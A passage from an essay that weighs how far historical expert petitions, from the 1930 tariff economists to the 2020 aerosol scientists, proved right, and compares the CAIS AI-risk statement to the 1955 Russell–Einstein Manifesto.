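|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,028 economists, 1930 | Good: names in the Congressional Record | High | Specific forecasts | A few thousand | Mostly right |
| Hundred authors, 1931 | Poor: 53 only named by the editors | Low | No common text | Undefined | Wrong |
| 364 economists, 1981 | Good: collected by university | High | Forecasts with no date or measure | Countable | Disputed |
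| Durban Declaration, 2000 | Moderate: e-mailed replies | Mixed, with a strong core | Specific facts | Millions | Right |
| HIV doubters, from 1991 | Uncertain | Mixed, with a few specialists | A request to reappraise | Undefined | Wrong |
| 239 scientists, 2020 | Good: named in a journal | High, if aerosol physics counts | Specific facts | Undefined | Right |

A list's length does not show whether it was right. The HIV doubters eventually had more than eight times as many names as the scientists who were right about airborne spread, but the longest list in the table was right.

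Field relevance does better, because it would have counted heavily against the hundred authors and in favour of the 1930 economists. But it depends on choosing the right field, and both Smoot and the WHO's defenders had a plausible argument for another one. It also can't settle a dispute where each side has a few real specialists. A reader who knew only that Duesberg was a distinguished virologist might have trusted the wrong AIDS list.

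Wording separates these cases best. All three lists that proved right or mostly right had a text with specific claims, and neither of the lists that proved wrong did. I suspect the main reason is that people with strong evidence risk less by being specific. Specific claims can still be false, as the satellite readings in Robinson's 1998 review were, but their specificity allowed other scientists to show the mistake.

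A specific text also makes the signatures less important. A doctor who looked up what had happened to people given infected blood would have learned more from that than from the 5,000 names. The names mattered mainly to readers who could not check the evidence themselves, including politicians who had to decide whether to buy the drugs.

The 364 economists are an exception to the pattern, because they were qualified, easy to trace and apparently representative of their profession, yet their forecasts were at best half right. A reader who applied the wording test in 1981 would have learned that the statement would be hard to check, but not that the economy was about to grow. The Durban Declaration is a different kind of exception, since its organisers recruited outsiders in a hurry but its claim was true.

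These cases cannot yield a success rate for the tests because they are not a random sample. People remember *A Hundred Authors Against Einstein* because Einstein was right, and they have forgotten hundreds of petitions that came to nothing. It is also easy to find good wording in a list already known to be correct. Even if the tests had picked the right side in four of five randomly drawn disputes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate would run from 28 to 99.5 per cent.

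### Existing facts and unprecedented events

The lists about relativity, AIDS and COVID-19 concerned facts that already existed. In 2000, for example, researchers could follow patients to find out whether HIV caused AIDS. The two groups of economists were making forecasts, but about familiar events. Countries had raised tariffs and retaliated many times before 1930, and economists had decades of recessions to study by 1981. Economists still disagree about the 1981 forecast more than forty years later.

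None of these lists forecast an event that had never happened. The closest earlier match to the CAIS statement is the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which eleven eminent intellectuals, most of them physicists, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It would do well on verification. The physicists knew what the bombs could do, but they were not experts on whether governments would use them.

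Seventy-one years later there has been no such war, and the warning has been neither confirmed nor refuted. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1955, the world would have had a 49 per cent chance of avoiding one so far (0.99⁷¹ ≈ 0.49). The manifesto may also have helped prevent the war it warned about, since it led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. The CAIS statement could remain unsettled for just as long, because it gives no date for the danger it describes, and a warning that persuades people to take precautions may look mistaken afterwards.
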